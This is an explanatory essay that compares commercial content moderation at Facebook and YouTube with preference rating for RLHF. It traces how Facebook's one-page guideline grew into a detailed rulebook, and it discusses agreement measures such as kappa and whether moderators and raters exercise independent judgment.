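# Commercial content moderation as a precedent for human judgment under detailed policy

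## Moderators, preference raters and what it means to contribute independently

Commercial content moderation is the paid review of users' posts against a platform's rules, usually by contractors. The term comes from Sarah T. Roberts, a scholar of information work, who defined it in *Behind the Screen* (2014) as the screening of user-generated content on social media platforms and other sites that rely on such material to attract visitors. Roberts found in *Commercial Content Moderation* (2016) that most moderators work in secret, for low wages and with little status. In addition to the public community standards, moderators at large platforms follow an internal rulebook that is longer and revised more often (Facebook's began as a single page). Platforms keep it private partly so that users cannot tailor posts to fall just within the rules.

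Companies that build AI systems hire preference raters, whose work resembles content moderation. Raters follow written guidelines to compare or score the answers of a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and developers use these judgments to train or test the model.

Content moderators and preference raters are both paid to decide large numbers of cases according to a company's written policy. Moderation has the longer record of how much of each decision comes from the policy and how much from the person applying it, although Meta, the owner of Facebook, is now cutting human moderators in favour of AI systems, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026).

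### One post in a moderator's queue

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook researchers on simulating the company's review system, calls each piece of work a job. A job begins when a user reports a post, or when a classifier, a program that estimates whether a post breaks a rule, flags one. Software sorts the jobs into queues by language, region and suspected offence, so one queue may hold only suspected hate speech from a single country. The moderator takes the next job and can leave the post up as benign, pass it to another reviewer, or enforce the rules, for instance by removing it.

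Moderators usually see more than the post itself. Coop, a review tool from the open-source project ROOST, shows the reported item along with the account behind it and the user's other posts. The moderator can open the policy, choose from a list of decisions, or skip the job.

*Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, gives the example of a video of poppies with relaxing music. The video looks harmless if its title is "My flower garden" but probably breaks the rules if the title promises a way to make opium without getting arrested. Pornography at the 42nd minute would be a problem whatever the title. Enforcement guidelines therefore specify which elements the moderator should look at, how much weight to give each one and sometimes in what order to consider them. The moderator then picks the violated policy from a decision tree,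 a branching menu of rule categories, and deletes the video, allows it or escalates it for further investigation. If a post breaks several rules, a ranking of offences determines which one to cite.

Accounts of the pace differ. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes a typical moderator who reviews hundreds of items a day, has seconds for each, and must memorise complex and changing policies. In *Hard Questions* (2018), Silver, Facebook's vice president of operations, denied that reviewers had quotas and wrote that the company encouraged them to take the time they needed. Both can be partly right, since Makhijani and colleagues report handling times from a few seconds to many minutes. The time depends a good deal on the type of post. At a chat platform that Roberts, Wood and Eadon call FanBase in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, established in-house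 moderators had to handle 500 reports a week, or about one every five minutes in a forty-hour week. One of them said that gore took about two seconds to recognise. Bullying takes longer because it often depends on how two people know each other. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, such posts go to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise, who can escalate them further.

### One comparison in a preference rater's day

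A preference rater is given a prompt, which is the text a user has typed to a chatbot, and two answers from a model. Suppose the user asks whether it is safe to take a painkiller after drinking. One answer is long, friendly and confident about doses, while the other is short, warns of the risks and recommends asking a pharmacist. Under the guidelines, a good answer is helpful, truthful and harmless. The rater reads both answers, perhaps looks something up, picks one and moves on to the next pair.

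*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), describes what happens to that choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. If several raters have seen the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority rule. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, which learns to predict the preferred answer and helps to train the chatbot. Some developers ask raters to rank many answers, or to give a yes or no. In 2022, a DeepMind team asked raters whether an answer broke particular rules, such as a ban on financial advice, which is close to moderation. When raters simply compare two answers, however, they cite no rule, and the developer receives only their choice.

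OpenAI's 2022 instructions told raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne points out that a rater could take those words as company policy, the community's standards or a matter for the rater's own conscience. In the painkiller case, the three readings could easily lead raters to prefer different answers. A cautious company might want the short answer, while the rater might find it useless to someone with a headache at midnight.

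Data workers also report having too little time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 American data workers, including raters of Google's products. Many work to an estimated time per task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, so the figures are better evidence of what workers complain about than of conditions across the industry.

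### Instruments, or contributors?

One answer came from Silver, who said Facebook wanted to "keep personal perspectives and biases out of the equation entirely", so that in theory two people reviewing the same post would always decide alike. When reviewers disagreed, Silver said the policy might not be prescriptive enough. The remedy was a clearer policy, together with weekly audits of a sample of decisions. On this view, a moderator's job is to apply someone else's judgment consistently.

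On the corresponding view of raters, which Coyne calls "extension", raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. On this view, if the designers think a rater got a case wrong, they have no reason not to overrule the rater. Coyne also describes two other views. Raters might supply evidence, about the facts or about public opinion, that the designers would be irrational to ignore. Or they might have a kind of authority as a representative sample of the population, so that their decisions bind the designers even when the designers disagree.

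These are views about the role that raters ought to have, but a company that wants raters to act as instruments may well end up with people who add something of their own. Roberts describes moderators whose employer's mandates supersede their own moral code, but whose work involves complicated judgments about the norms of places where they may never have lived. Even a perfectly obedient moderator has to supply some knowledge of those norms.

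TSPA describes an "information first" decision tree that reduces the moderator's role. The moderator only labels features of the post, such as a claim about a false cure for COVID-19, and software derives the enforcement decision from the combination of labels. But another of TSPA's sample labels is harmful speech against a protected characteristic, and applying it takes judgment, so some of the moderator's discretion has moved from choosing the enforcement action to labeling the post.

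"Independent contributor" has at least four meanings, and such a worker can be independent in one sense but not the others.

Gap-filling means deciding a case that the written rules leave open. After the rapper XXXTentacion was shot dead in June 2018, Facebook's contract moderators had to review a large number of posts about him. Some mocked his death. Others brought up his arrest for domestic battery against his pregnant girlfriend and called him an abuser. According to BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death*, moderators could delete such a post, mark it as cruel (which blurred the image and sent the user a warning), mark it as insensitive (a warning without the blur) or leave it alone. Mockery of a death would typically get "mark as cruel", but the rules were unclear on this unusual case, and moderators still had to choose an option.

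A stable difference is a lasting tendency of one worker to decide a kind of case differently from equally trained colleagues. Something close to an example comes from the text labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026). In one round, a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while two returning colleagues found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Random mistakes alone are unlikely to produce such a large gap in one direction. But the gap may reflect the new annotator's experience rather than outlook, and a single round cannot show that the tendency lasted.

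Final say is the power to have one's decision stand when the policy owner, the team that writes the rules, disagrees. A moderator lacks it if an auditor can mark the decision as wrong and lower the moderator's accuracy score. Crowdworkers on a 2022 project at the AI developer Anthropic came closer to having it. As Coyne recounts, the researchers mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement, though they banned a few for very poor work. A choice that the researchers would have made differently could therefore go into the data unchanged. The crowdworkers had this freedom only for as long as the researchers allowed it.

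Workers have a voice when they have a working way to get a rule changed. FanBase's moderators had one. After the 2020 American election they saw more false claims of a stolen vote in right-wing chat rooms and had no settled policy for them. The team, including new analysts, argued for an hour or two about fairness, the company's image and whether their own left-leaning politics were influencing the discussion. In the end they seem to have warned some individual users. Roberts and colleagues treat the episode as a first attempt at a company-wide policy on misinformation. Max Breen, a moderator at a firm that Roberts calls MegaTech, got a hearing but not a voice in this sense. He objected repeatedly to the rule that blackface was not hate speech by default, and the policy team listened every time but never changed the rule.

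The combination of different kinds of independence in a job affects what a company gets from the worker. A contractor may fill gaps in the policy every hour but have no way to tell the policy owner that the gaps exist. A rater with final say over a comparison may click at random because they are short of time.

### Why disagreement is weak evidence

If two moderators see the same post and only one removes it, they may have different views of the post, or one of them may have been at the end of a shift and missed the caption. Their disagreement alone doesn't show that each is exercising independent judgment.

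Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement*, built this distinction into a system that Facebook used to combine several reviewers' decisions. They treat bias as "a trait of the individual" and attribute noise to subjective or ambiguous guidelines, or to simple mistakes made under fatigue and pressure. The system estimates a confusion matrix for each reviewer, a table of how often that person gives each label to posts of each true type. A reviewer who wrongly removes many harmless posts but rarely misses a harmful one has a different table from a colleague who errs equally in both directions.

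The scheme suits its purpose of getting more accurate decisions from fewer reviews, but it fits the question of independence less well. It counts ambiguous guidelines as a source of noise, although those are the guidelines whose gaps moderators have to fill. A moderator who thinks hard about an unclear case and one who guesses can produce the same data. The system also assumes that each post has one true label, so it counts a reviewer's considered and lasting disagreement with the policy as error. Below, "noise" means only variation that reflects no lasting view, such as variation caused by slips, fatigue or haste.

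### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two people make the same decision. It flatters them when one decision is much more common than the other. Two moderators who left up nearly everything without reading it would agree nearly all the time. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

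kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Take 400 posts, of which 50 break the rules. Two moderators, A and B, are each right 90% of the time, on harmful and harmless posts alike, and their errors are independent of each other. Each correctly removes 45 of the 50 bad posts and wrongly removes 35 of the 350 good ones, which makes 80 removals. On average their decisions fall out like this:

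| | B removes | B leaves up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A removes | 44 | 36 | 80 |
| A leaves up | 36 | 284 | 320 |
| Total | 80 | 320 | 400 |

The two moderators agree on 44 + 284 = 328 posts, or 82%. The error rates give the same figure, since both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If each moderator had instead removed 20% of the posts at random, both would remove a given post with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both would leave it up with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They would therefore agree by chance on 68% of posts. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.44.

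So two moderators who are each right nine times out of ten can have only a modest kappa, even though all 72 of their disagreements are slips rather than differences of opinion. Kappa also depends on the mix of posts. If 200 of the 400 broke the rules, the same moderators with the same error rates would still agree on 82%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.64. One queue may therefore have a lower kappa than another only because violations are rarer there.

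The correction can be large. Across all rounds of the mental health study, raw agreement on whether stigma was present was 0.66, while AC1, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.40.

High agreement also does not prove that the written policy produced it. The example assumed that errors are independent, but real ones often are not. Nguyen and colleagues observed that reviewers tend to make more mistakes on harder cases. Two moderators who misread the same slang in the same way will agree with each other for reasons that have little to do with the policy.

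### Asking the same person twice

Giving moderator A the same 400 posts some months later, when A has forgotten them, would separate noise from a stable difference. If A's errors were slips, A will make new ones and match the earlier decisions on about 82% of the posts, no more often than A matches B. If the errors came from settled views, A will repeat every one of them and match the earlier decisions completely, while agreement with B stays at 82%. The kappa between A and B is 0.44 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish slips from settled views.

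Researchers who have tried to separate noise from stable differences between people mostly find both. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) collected numerical judgments of ambiguous pictures, and some people repeated the task five months later. The correlation was about 0.67 between different people's scores and 0.788 between the same person's earlier and later scores. People disagreed with their own earlier scores, but less than they disagreed with one another, so part of the disagreement was noise and part reflected stable differences between people.

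*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is closer to preference rating because its annotators judged pairs of responses, although they scored how similar the two were, not which was better. Agreement between annotators on overall similarity was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373 (a measure related to kappa that also works for rating scales). When annotators scored a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no score changed by more than one point on the five-point scale. This suggests that the differences between annotators were stable, although staying within one point is a looser standard of agreement than alpha.

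The opposite pattern also occurs. The annotators in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) scored texts for how subjective they were, and their first scores correlated poorly with one another. When two of them later rescored 250 of the texts, their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with their own first scores (0.579 and 0.419). Most of their initial disagreement therefore did not come from a lasting difference of view. It may have been noise, or they may have come to understand the scale in the same way between rounds.

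*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeating judgments takes time and money and can make people careless, which would make them look noisier than they are. People who remember their first answer can also just give it again, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Even a stable difference between people may not reflect careful thought. A moderator who learned a rule wrongly in training will apply the wrong version every time, and a rater who takes "harmless" to mean company policy will consistently differ from a colleague who takes it to mean common decency.

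Further evidence therefore has to come from patterns across cases. Slips should be scattered across all sorts of posts. If nearly all of A's 35 wrongful removals are jokes about religion, and so are the next month's, the difference comes from something consistent about A. If the pattern continues after someone has explained the rule to A again, misunderstanding is a poor explanation, and A probably disagrees with the rule or reads the jokes differently.

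Few studies even collect repeated judgments from the same annotator. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported testing whether annotators agreed with themselves.

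## How Facebook replaced a one-page guideline with a rulebook

Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, reconstructed the early history of Facebook's internal rulebook from leaked documents and interviews, mostly with the managers who wrote and ran it. In the late 2000s the guidance was about a page long. Dave Willner, who later headed the policy team, remembered a list of things to delete, "things like Hitler and naked people", with no explanation of why they were on it. Charlotte Willner, who was already moderating there, said that most of her training came down to "Feel bad? Take it down". Dave Willner told ProPublica that the page ended with an instruction to take down anything else that made the moderator uncomfortable. That last line is a residual clause, a general instruction that follows a list of specific rules and leaves other cases to the worker's judgment.

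YouTube began in much the same way. Mora-Blanco, one of its early moderators, told Type Investigations (2016) that she had no real job description. In 2006 her team of ten worked from a single page of bullet points on subjects such as animal abuse, blood and nudity. Nicole Wong, a lawyer at Google, which owned YouTube, recalled taking down an untitled video of a man being beaten. The man turned out to be an Egyptian protester, and the video was an important record of human rights abuse, so YouTube put it back and wrote another exception to its rule against violence.

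### Rules and standards

Klonick explains the change using legal theory's distinction between standards, such as "Don't drive too fast", and rules, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. A standard states the purpose and leaves people to work out what it requires. It can adapt to new circumstances, but two people may apply it differently, and a prejudiced person can use it to disguise bias. A rule is easier to enforce and leaves less room for whim, but it catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones, such as someone driving at 64 in thick fog. Facebook's single page mixed the two, since nudity is fairly easy to see but discomfort depends on who is looking.

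Willner thought standards would fail even if the moderators had similar backgrounds. He said that forty college students told to delete all racist speech would not agree about what is racist. Most early moderators were recent graduates in California, and most users were American students. Then the user base spread abroad, the number of posts grew, and Facebook opened offices in Dublin in 2009 and, with an outsourcing partner, in Hyderabad in 2010. The company could no longer count on its moderators to have the same gut feelings as the people who ran it.

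Willner wrote most of the first full draft. Klonick dates it to 2009 and puts it at roughly 15,000 words, but ProPublica gives the same length for the rulebook Willner left behind in 2013, so the figure may belong to a later version. The rules were meant to produce the same decision on a post whoever moderated it. Willner described the work as technical writing. He said moderators can't be told to delete photos with ugly clothes in them, because they will disagree about what is ugly, so "You have to say 'delete photos with orange hats in them.'" Facebook's public Community Standards came later and drew partly on the internal rules.

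If moderators are told to remove orange hats instead of ugly clothing, they will remove a stylish orange hat and leave a hideous green coat. Someone still has to decide that orange hats are ugly, but that person now works at headquarters and decides once for everyone.

Techdirt's *Post No Evil* reproduces an account of how Facebook's rule on breastfeeding photos developed. In it, a Facebook employee explains that the only objective sign of breastfeeding was that the baby's lips were touching the nipple. Moderators could apply this test without any opinion about breastfeeding, but they would have to remove a mother's photo if her baby had just turned its head.

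Other questions were harder to turn into rules. Willner remarked that there are no "art pixels" in an image, and came to treat art as an exception to the bans on nudity or violence rather than as a category of its own. Jud Hoffman, who joined as global policy manager, could not simply ban a racial slur that Black Americans also used among themselves. Bullying was harder still, because it depends on a relationship that moderators could not see. Hoffman's team generally settled on removing a post if a private individual reported it and said that it was about them and they didn't like it. This spared moderators a judgment they could not make and in effect let whoever complained decide. Hoffman was sure that people gamed the rule.

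### Counting the details of a threat

For threats of violence, Hoffman's team stopped asking moderators to judge whether the writer was serious and had them count details instead. A post had to come down if it specified any three of a time, a place, a method and a target. In 2012 someone leaked a manual from oDesk, a firm that moderated for Facebook. The manual is oDesk's version of Facebook's rules, not the original, but it includes worked examples. It also lists threats that count as credible without three details, such as threats against a head of state or a specific police officer and threats that offer a bounty.

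The table applies the count to two examples from that manual and three from training files that leaked in 2017.

| Post | Details present | Facebook's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to stab Lisa H. at the frat party | Method, target, place | Credible |
| A threat to blow up the planet this New Year's Eve | Method, time, arguably target | Not credible |
| "Someone shoot Trump" | Method, target | Remove, because he is a head of state |
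| "I'm going to kill you" | Target | Not credible |
| Instructions for breaking a woman's neck | Method | Can stay up |

Lisa H. is an easy case. On a literal count of the details, the threat to blow up the planet seems to qualify too, but it is presumably excluded by a proviso in brackets that the threat should be "not impossible to carry out". A moderator can see without training that blowing up the planet is impossible. But a moderator who reads a threat to blow up a stadium also has to decide whether the writer could do it, and the four details don't help with that.

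The count also leaves out relevant facts, such as who is making the threat. "I'm going to kill you" is more serious from a violent former husband who has the address than from a stranger losing an argument. According to the training files, reprinted in The Irish Times' *Facebook's secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*, Facebook reasoned that people vent online and that violent language is usually not credible until it becomes specific. That is probably true of most such posts. A moderator who suspected that a post was an exception could escalate it, but the checklist had no item for that suspicion.

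### Three tiers and a second opinion

Klonick describes three tiers of staff. Front-line moderators, known as Tier 3, did most of the daily reviewing, typically from call centres in countries such as the Philippines, India, Turkey and Mexico. Tier 2 moderators supervised them, handled urgent matters such as suicide and terrorism, and checked random samples of their decisions. Tier 1 consisted mainly of lawyers and policymakers at headquarters. Under the 2012 manual, front-line staff had to escalate posts on certain subjects, including Holocaust denial, attacks on Atatürk and maps of Kurdistan, regardless of their own judgment.

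Facebook often sent the same post to several front-line moderators. If they disagreed, they did not get to argue their case. Instead, a supervisor, known as a Tier 2 moderator, reassessed the post and made the final decision.

This arrangement is good at catching slips. If two moderators are each right on 90% of 400 posts and their errors are independent, then on average they disagree on 72 posts, which go to the supervisor, and are both wrong on only 4, which go through as agreed decisions. If they instead make exactly the same errors, because they misunderstand the same rule or find the same pictures offensive, they are both wrong on 40 posts and never disagree, so duplicate review catches none of these errors. The random samples might still catch them if the supervisor does not make the same errors.

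### Open-mouth kissing in India

Klonick describes something like this shared error in a footnote. It occurred while Facebook was training moderators in India in 2010 and 2011 and still refining its rules on sexual images. Nudity was fairly easy to define by what was visible, but a fully clothed person can be in a highly sexual position. One group of moderators received a list of observable features that made a picture too sexual, ending with an instruction to take down anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. "Within a day or two, we saw a spike of incorrect decisions," said Hoffman. The team was removing flagged pictures of open-mouth kissing.

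The episode is a rough natural experiment because the same people had both kinds of instruction on the same list. Kissing was presumably not among the listed features, since Hoffman called the removals incorrect, so the moderators most likely applied their own sense of what is sexual through the clause at the bottom. The errors Hoffman described were removals of one kind of picture, which suggests a shared view more than random error.

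A second comparison is with moderators in California, who had worked under almost the same clause a few years earlier. Klonick records no spike of errors among them. They were surely using their own feelings too, but their feelings resembled those of the colleagues who decided which answers were correct, and Klonick calls Facebook's norms distinctly American. Personal judgment may have been just as common in California but harder to notice. The comparison is loose, since the volume of posts had changed and perhaps the checking had too.

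Klonick treats the removals as cultural bias, an accusation that recurs in later complaints about Indian moderators. A kinder reading is that the moderators were following Facebook's instruction to act on what they felt. The decisions that Facebook treated as correct reflected an American view of kissing that nobody seems to have written on the list. Facebook may have fixed this omission with its 2012 manual, which expressly allows kissing and groping, "even for same-sex individuals".

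All of this rests on one recollection from a manager whose team was trying to get rid of such clauses. Hoffman gave no number of removals, no error rate from before the clause and no comparison with Indian moderators who worked without it. The footnote does not include the moderators' own accounts. A local trainer might have told them that kissing counted, or a handful of people might have made most of the removals. A day or two is also too short to show a stable difference. The story makes it plausible that a residual clause lets in a good deal of the worker's own judgment, but it does not show how much, or whether anyone had thought carefully about the pictures.

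### From one page to 1,400

The rulebook kept growing, partly because Facebook answered its critics with exceptions. In 2016 moderators removed "The Terror of War", the photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, after a Norwegian writer posted it. They later removed it from the pages of a national newspaper and of Norway's prime minister. The moderators were following their training. Gillespie (2018) points out in *Custodians of the Internet* that Facebook had used this photograph in training as an example of a post to remove, despite its historical significance. Much of the press nevertheless called the decision thoughtless or even automatic.

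Facebook reversed the decision after worldwide criticism. By 2017 its guidelines allowed some newsworthy nudity under the heading "terror of war", but not child nudity in pictures of the Holocaust. Klonick suspects that moderators had removed the photograph thousands of times before. Any who thought the rule foolish apparently had no effect on it, but a newspaper editor and a prime minister got it changed within days.

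In a comment republished by Data & Society, Gillespie describes a general pattern in which users flag posts, low-level workers remove them under the company's rules, critics object, and Facebook adds exceptions. Inforrm (2017), a media law blog, likewise interpreted the rules as products of past legal and public relations battles.

The Guardian obtained more than 100 Facebook manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts in May 2017. Some of the rules drew rather strange distinctions. Moderators had to allow "handmade" art showing sexual activity but not digital art showing it. They left up photos of non-sexual child abuse without a warning but put a warning on videos of it. They removed either if the user had shared it with "sadism and celebration", and Morris (2017) reports that the same exception applied to violent imagery generally. So after checking the medium, moderators still had to judge the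 user's attitude to what they had shared.

A month later, ProPublica published Facebook's training slides on hate speech. Facebook protected people from attack on the basis of traits such as race, sex and religion. Moderators had to treat a group described by two traits as an unprotected subset unless both traits were protected. "White men" combines race and sex, so moderators had to delete attacks on white men. "Black children" combines race with age, which was not on the list, so many attacks on Black children could stay up. Under this rule, a congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims stayed up, while a Black poet lost her account for a week for writing that all white people are racist. Another rule let users call migrants "filthy" but not "filth".

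The slides often explain these outcomes better than prejudice among moderators does, though ProPublica reports complaints from Black activists who saw prejudice in them. ProPublica also found deleted posts on racism that did not seem to break any rule. In those cases, either a moderator misapplied the policy or a gap in it left room for a personal reaction. Someone looking only at deleted posts would struggle to tell which deletions the rules required.

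In April 2018 Facebook published its standards in much greater detail. *Here's What Facebook Won't Let You Post* puts them at nearly 8,000 words. That December, The New York Times published *Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech*, based on files leaked by an employee. The files ran to more than 1,400 pages, about 200 of them on hate speech. They were dozens of slide decks and spreadsheets from different parts of the company, with no master file. Facebook said the files were just for training, but moderators said they consulted them daily. The page counts are a poor measure of growth, because each leaker passed on whatever they had, but the rulebook had clearly become far too long to remember.

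Some of the rules were also wrong. The file on the Balkans still listed the war criminal Ratko Mladic as a fugitive, although police had arrested him in 2011. On one slide he appeared as "Rodney Young", apparently because of a translation program. A slide about India stated that any post degrading an entire religion broke Indian law, but a legal scholar told the newspaper that this was untrue. In Myanmar, Facebook had banned praise for Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group that incited violence against Muslims, but its guidelines still required moderators to leave up posts supporting the group. Facebook fixed this only after the newspaper asked about it.

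A moderator in Myanmar may well have known what Ma Ba Tha was. Removing its supporters' posts would have followed the policy Facebook had announced but broken its written rules. The Times found that moderators had few ways to report such gaps in the rules, and one moderator said there was little incentive to try.

They filled other gaps anyway. One moderator described an office where the rule was to approve any post that nobody on hand could read. Facebook said this broke its policy and blamed middle managers at the contractors. The office was in a sense acting independently of headquarters, but nobody was judging the posts approved under this rule, and some that called for ethnic cleansing may have stayed up as a result.

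The rulebook also still contained standards. Moderators handling posts about Pakistan were told to avoid starting a "PR fire" or doing anything else that might harm Facebook's reputation. A contractor can't tell from a post which decision will embarrass the company. The warning is about as vague as "Feel bad? Take it down", but it requires moderators to guess at the effect on Facebook rather than go by their own feelings.

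Guernsey Press' *Facebook guidelines 'allow abuse targeted at public figures'* (2021) summarised a further leak to the Guardian, about the rules for public figures. The 2012 manual already allowed empty threats against Paul McCartney but not against Barack Obama. By 2017 anyone with more than 100,000 followers on a social media platform counted as a public figure. In 2021 users could call for a public figure's death as long as they did not tag the person, but direct threats of severe physical harm remained forbidden. Moderators therefore had to distinguish wishing someone dead from threatening to kill them, often in posts full of jokes and slang.

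Users knew less about the rules than the moderators who applied them. Facebook did not add definitions of "praise", "support" and "representation" to its public standard on dangerous organisations until 23 June 2021, according to the Oversight Board, which reviews some of its decisions. Moderators had internal guidance on what "support" meant.

### Are moderators like judges?

Klonick argues that moderators act in a capacity "very similar to that of a judge". They learn which facts are relevant, apply multi-part tests and reason from the examples in the manual. They also learn to set aside their first reactions. Klonick cites experiments in which Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people legal problems designed to provoke political bias. Judges, and to a lesser degree lawyers, largely agreed with one another whatever their politics, while law students and the public tended to decide along political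 lines. Klonick reasons that if legal training can help people resist political bias, training in Facebook's rules can too.

The experiments provide weaker support than they appear to, because none of the participants was a moderator. Judges have years of education and practice, while many of the moderators The New York Times described came from call centres and left after a few months. The comparison also concerns one particular virtue of judges, that one can replace another without changing the result. Willner wanted this consistency, but it is little evidence that the person deciding exercises independent judgment.

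The opposing view is that Facebook denies its front-line staff discretion by design. Caplan's *Content or Context Moderation?*, which draws on interviews with ten platforms, calls the approach of Facebook and Google "industrial". One team writes the policy and another enforces it, which makes decisions more consistent but less sensitive to context. Smaller companies tend to do both jobs in the same place. Sasha Rosse, who helped train the first team in Hyderabad, wanted rules clear enough to teach the job to someone who had never been exposed to anything outside their village. The New York Times reported that by 2018 Facebook was telling moderators to follow the rules "blindly", and that one of Facebook's own counterterrorism experts thought the company should consider leaving more decisions to moderators because they might know local politics better.

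Sarah T. Roberts gave another reason to doubt the comparison when she told Vice that moderation exists at root to protect the platform's brand and limit its liability. Moderators are following instructions when they worry about a "PR fire," but it would be corrupt for a judge to consider the court's reputation with advertisers when ruling.

Klonick's comparison of moderators to judges fits their reasoning better than their authority. Moderators weigh captions and decide whether a threat is possible. But under the manual they are not expected to reason from earlier decisions as a common-law judge would, and their own decisions set no precedent for colleagues. A supervisor can overrule them without hearing an argument. The people at Facebook who most resembled judges were in Tier 1, and they could also rewrite the rules.

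Facebook meant to leave moderators no discretion, but it did not fully succeed. Under the 2012 manual, a swastika was an automatic violation unless the caption suggested that the user was not promoting it. A swastika is easy to spot, but the caption may be sarcastic. Many of the other exceptions that Facebook added to soften rigid rules likewise bring back the questions about meaning that Willner had tried to remove. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) describes a more recent division of labour in which algorithms pass only unclear or particularly sensitive posts to people. Moderators in such a system may therefore have to use more judgment per post than their predecessors did, even under a longer rulebook.

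## Two American workplaces: arguing with the policy team and being scored by auditors

At the company that Roberts calls MegaTech, a moderator who thought a rule was wrong could tell the people who had written it. The moderators were contractors, but they worked on the firm's Silicon Valley campus and met every week with Security and Policy, or SecPol. This group of four or five people set the rules for user videos. Between meetings, moderators could send SecPol any video they were unsure how to handle, or one that broke no particular rule but that they thought should come down.

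Max Breen used the meetings to argue, without success, against the rule that blackface was not hate speech by default. He remembered having "probably ten meltdowns" about it and credited SecPol with never shutting him up. He had regular access to the policy owner and a real hearing, but no final say over the rule or even a single video, because SecPol made the ultimate decisions about what could stay on the site.

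A longtime moderator who had become a manager told Roberts that the job means putting one's own beliefs aside, which fits her claim that a company's mandates supersede its moderators' moral codes. As far as an interview can show, Breen did this at his desk, where he judged 1,500 to 2,000 videos a day, mostly from thumbnails, and seems to have left blackface up as the rule required. In meetings, however, he kept arguing from his own moral code. Because he followed the rule, his decisions would have matched those of a colleague who had no objection to blackface. Disagreement between moderators is weak evidence of independent judgment, and Breen's case suggests that agreement is also a poor guide to whether they have it.

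Roberts thinks that moderators' values sometimes affect what stays up. Hillary Adams posted a video on YouTube of her father, a Texas judge, beating her when she was a teenager. It seemed to break YouTube's rules on violence against children, but it stayed up and drew more than two million views in two days. Roberts infers that someone among YouTube's moderators must have been on Adams's side, but this is a guess. YouTube had been making exceptions for evidence of abuse since its early years, so even a moderator with no sympathy for Adams might have left the video up.

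Josh Santos, who did Breen's job a year later, was less impressed by the meetings. He said that full-time staff told the contractors they had as much say over policy as anyone, which was "not true at all". He and a colleague complained that SecPol left up graphic footage of the war in Syria but removed very similar footage of Mexico's drug war. SecPol replied that the drug war was not newsworthy enough. Santos suspected that one member of the team cared more about the Middle East. In his experience, the rules changed only when the company had a legal or publicity problem, for instance after the press reported that it was hosting Al-Qaeda videos. Caitlyn Brooks, three months into the job, noticed the same inconsistency over Mexico. She did not know the reason but followed the rule.

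Santos found the process for reporting suicide threats to the authorities too cumbersome and introduced a quicker one, which his colleagues adopted. This was voice in the full sense, although it concerned how to pass on a video rather than what the site should allow. Moderators also had limited time to press a case, because their contracts ran for a year and, after a three-month break, they could return for at most one more.

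These recollections come from three people at one firm and don't include SecPol's side of the argument, but they do show that a contractor could disagree openly with a rule while continuing to apply it.

### The audit in Phoenix

Facebook's moderators in Phoenix, Arizona, worked for Cognizant, an outsourcing firm, and rarely dealt with Facebook directly. About 1,000 people moderated posts at the site for $28,800 a year. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees there and gave them pseudonyms. One, Miguel, handled up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. Facebook (2018) had described its reviewers as "focused on accuracy, not quotas". Miguel had no quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s.

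His accuracy score, the share of his audited decisions that matched the answer key, came from a weekly audit:

1. Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week. For each post he had to decide whether it broke the rules and, if so, pick the rule it broke. Removing the right post for the wrong reason counted as an error.
2. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of these decisions at random.
3. A quality assurance worker, or QA, reviewed them. The QA also worked for Cognizant and earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel.
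4. Full-time Facebook employees audited some of the QA's decisions, and the two rounds of review together produced the score.
5. The target was 95%. A moderator who fell below it was at risk of losing the job.
6. Miguel could appeal to the QA against an error, which moderators called "getting the point back". Cognizant had recently made this harder by requiring a subject matter expert, another contractor on an extra dollar an hour, to approve the appeal first.

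So the decision that counted as correct in an audit usually came from a colleague on slightly better pay. Facebook's own staff checked only some of these decisions. Contractors with too many errors could take their appeals to Facebook for a final decision, but Newton heard that Cognizant sometimes fired people before Facebook had worked through the backlog.

Miguel thought the score was fake. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," he said, and pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct. The audit missed any error that everyone shared, as did Facebook's earlier practice of sending a post to several moderators.

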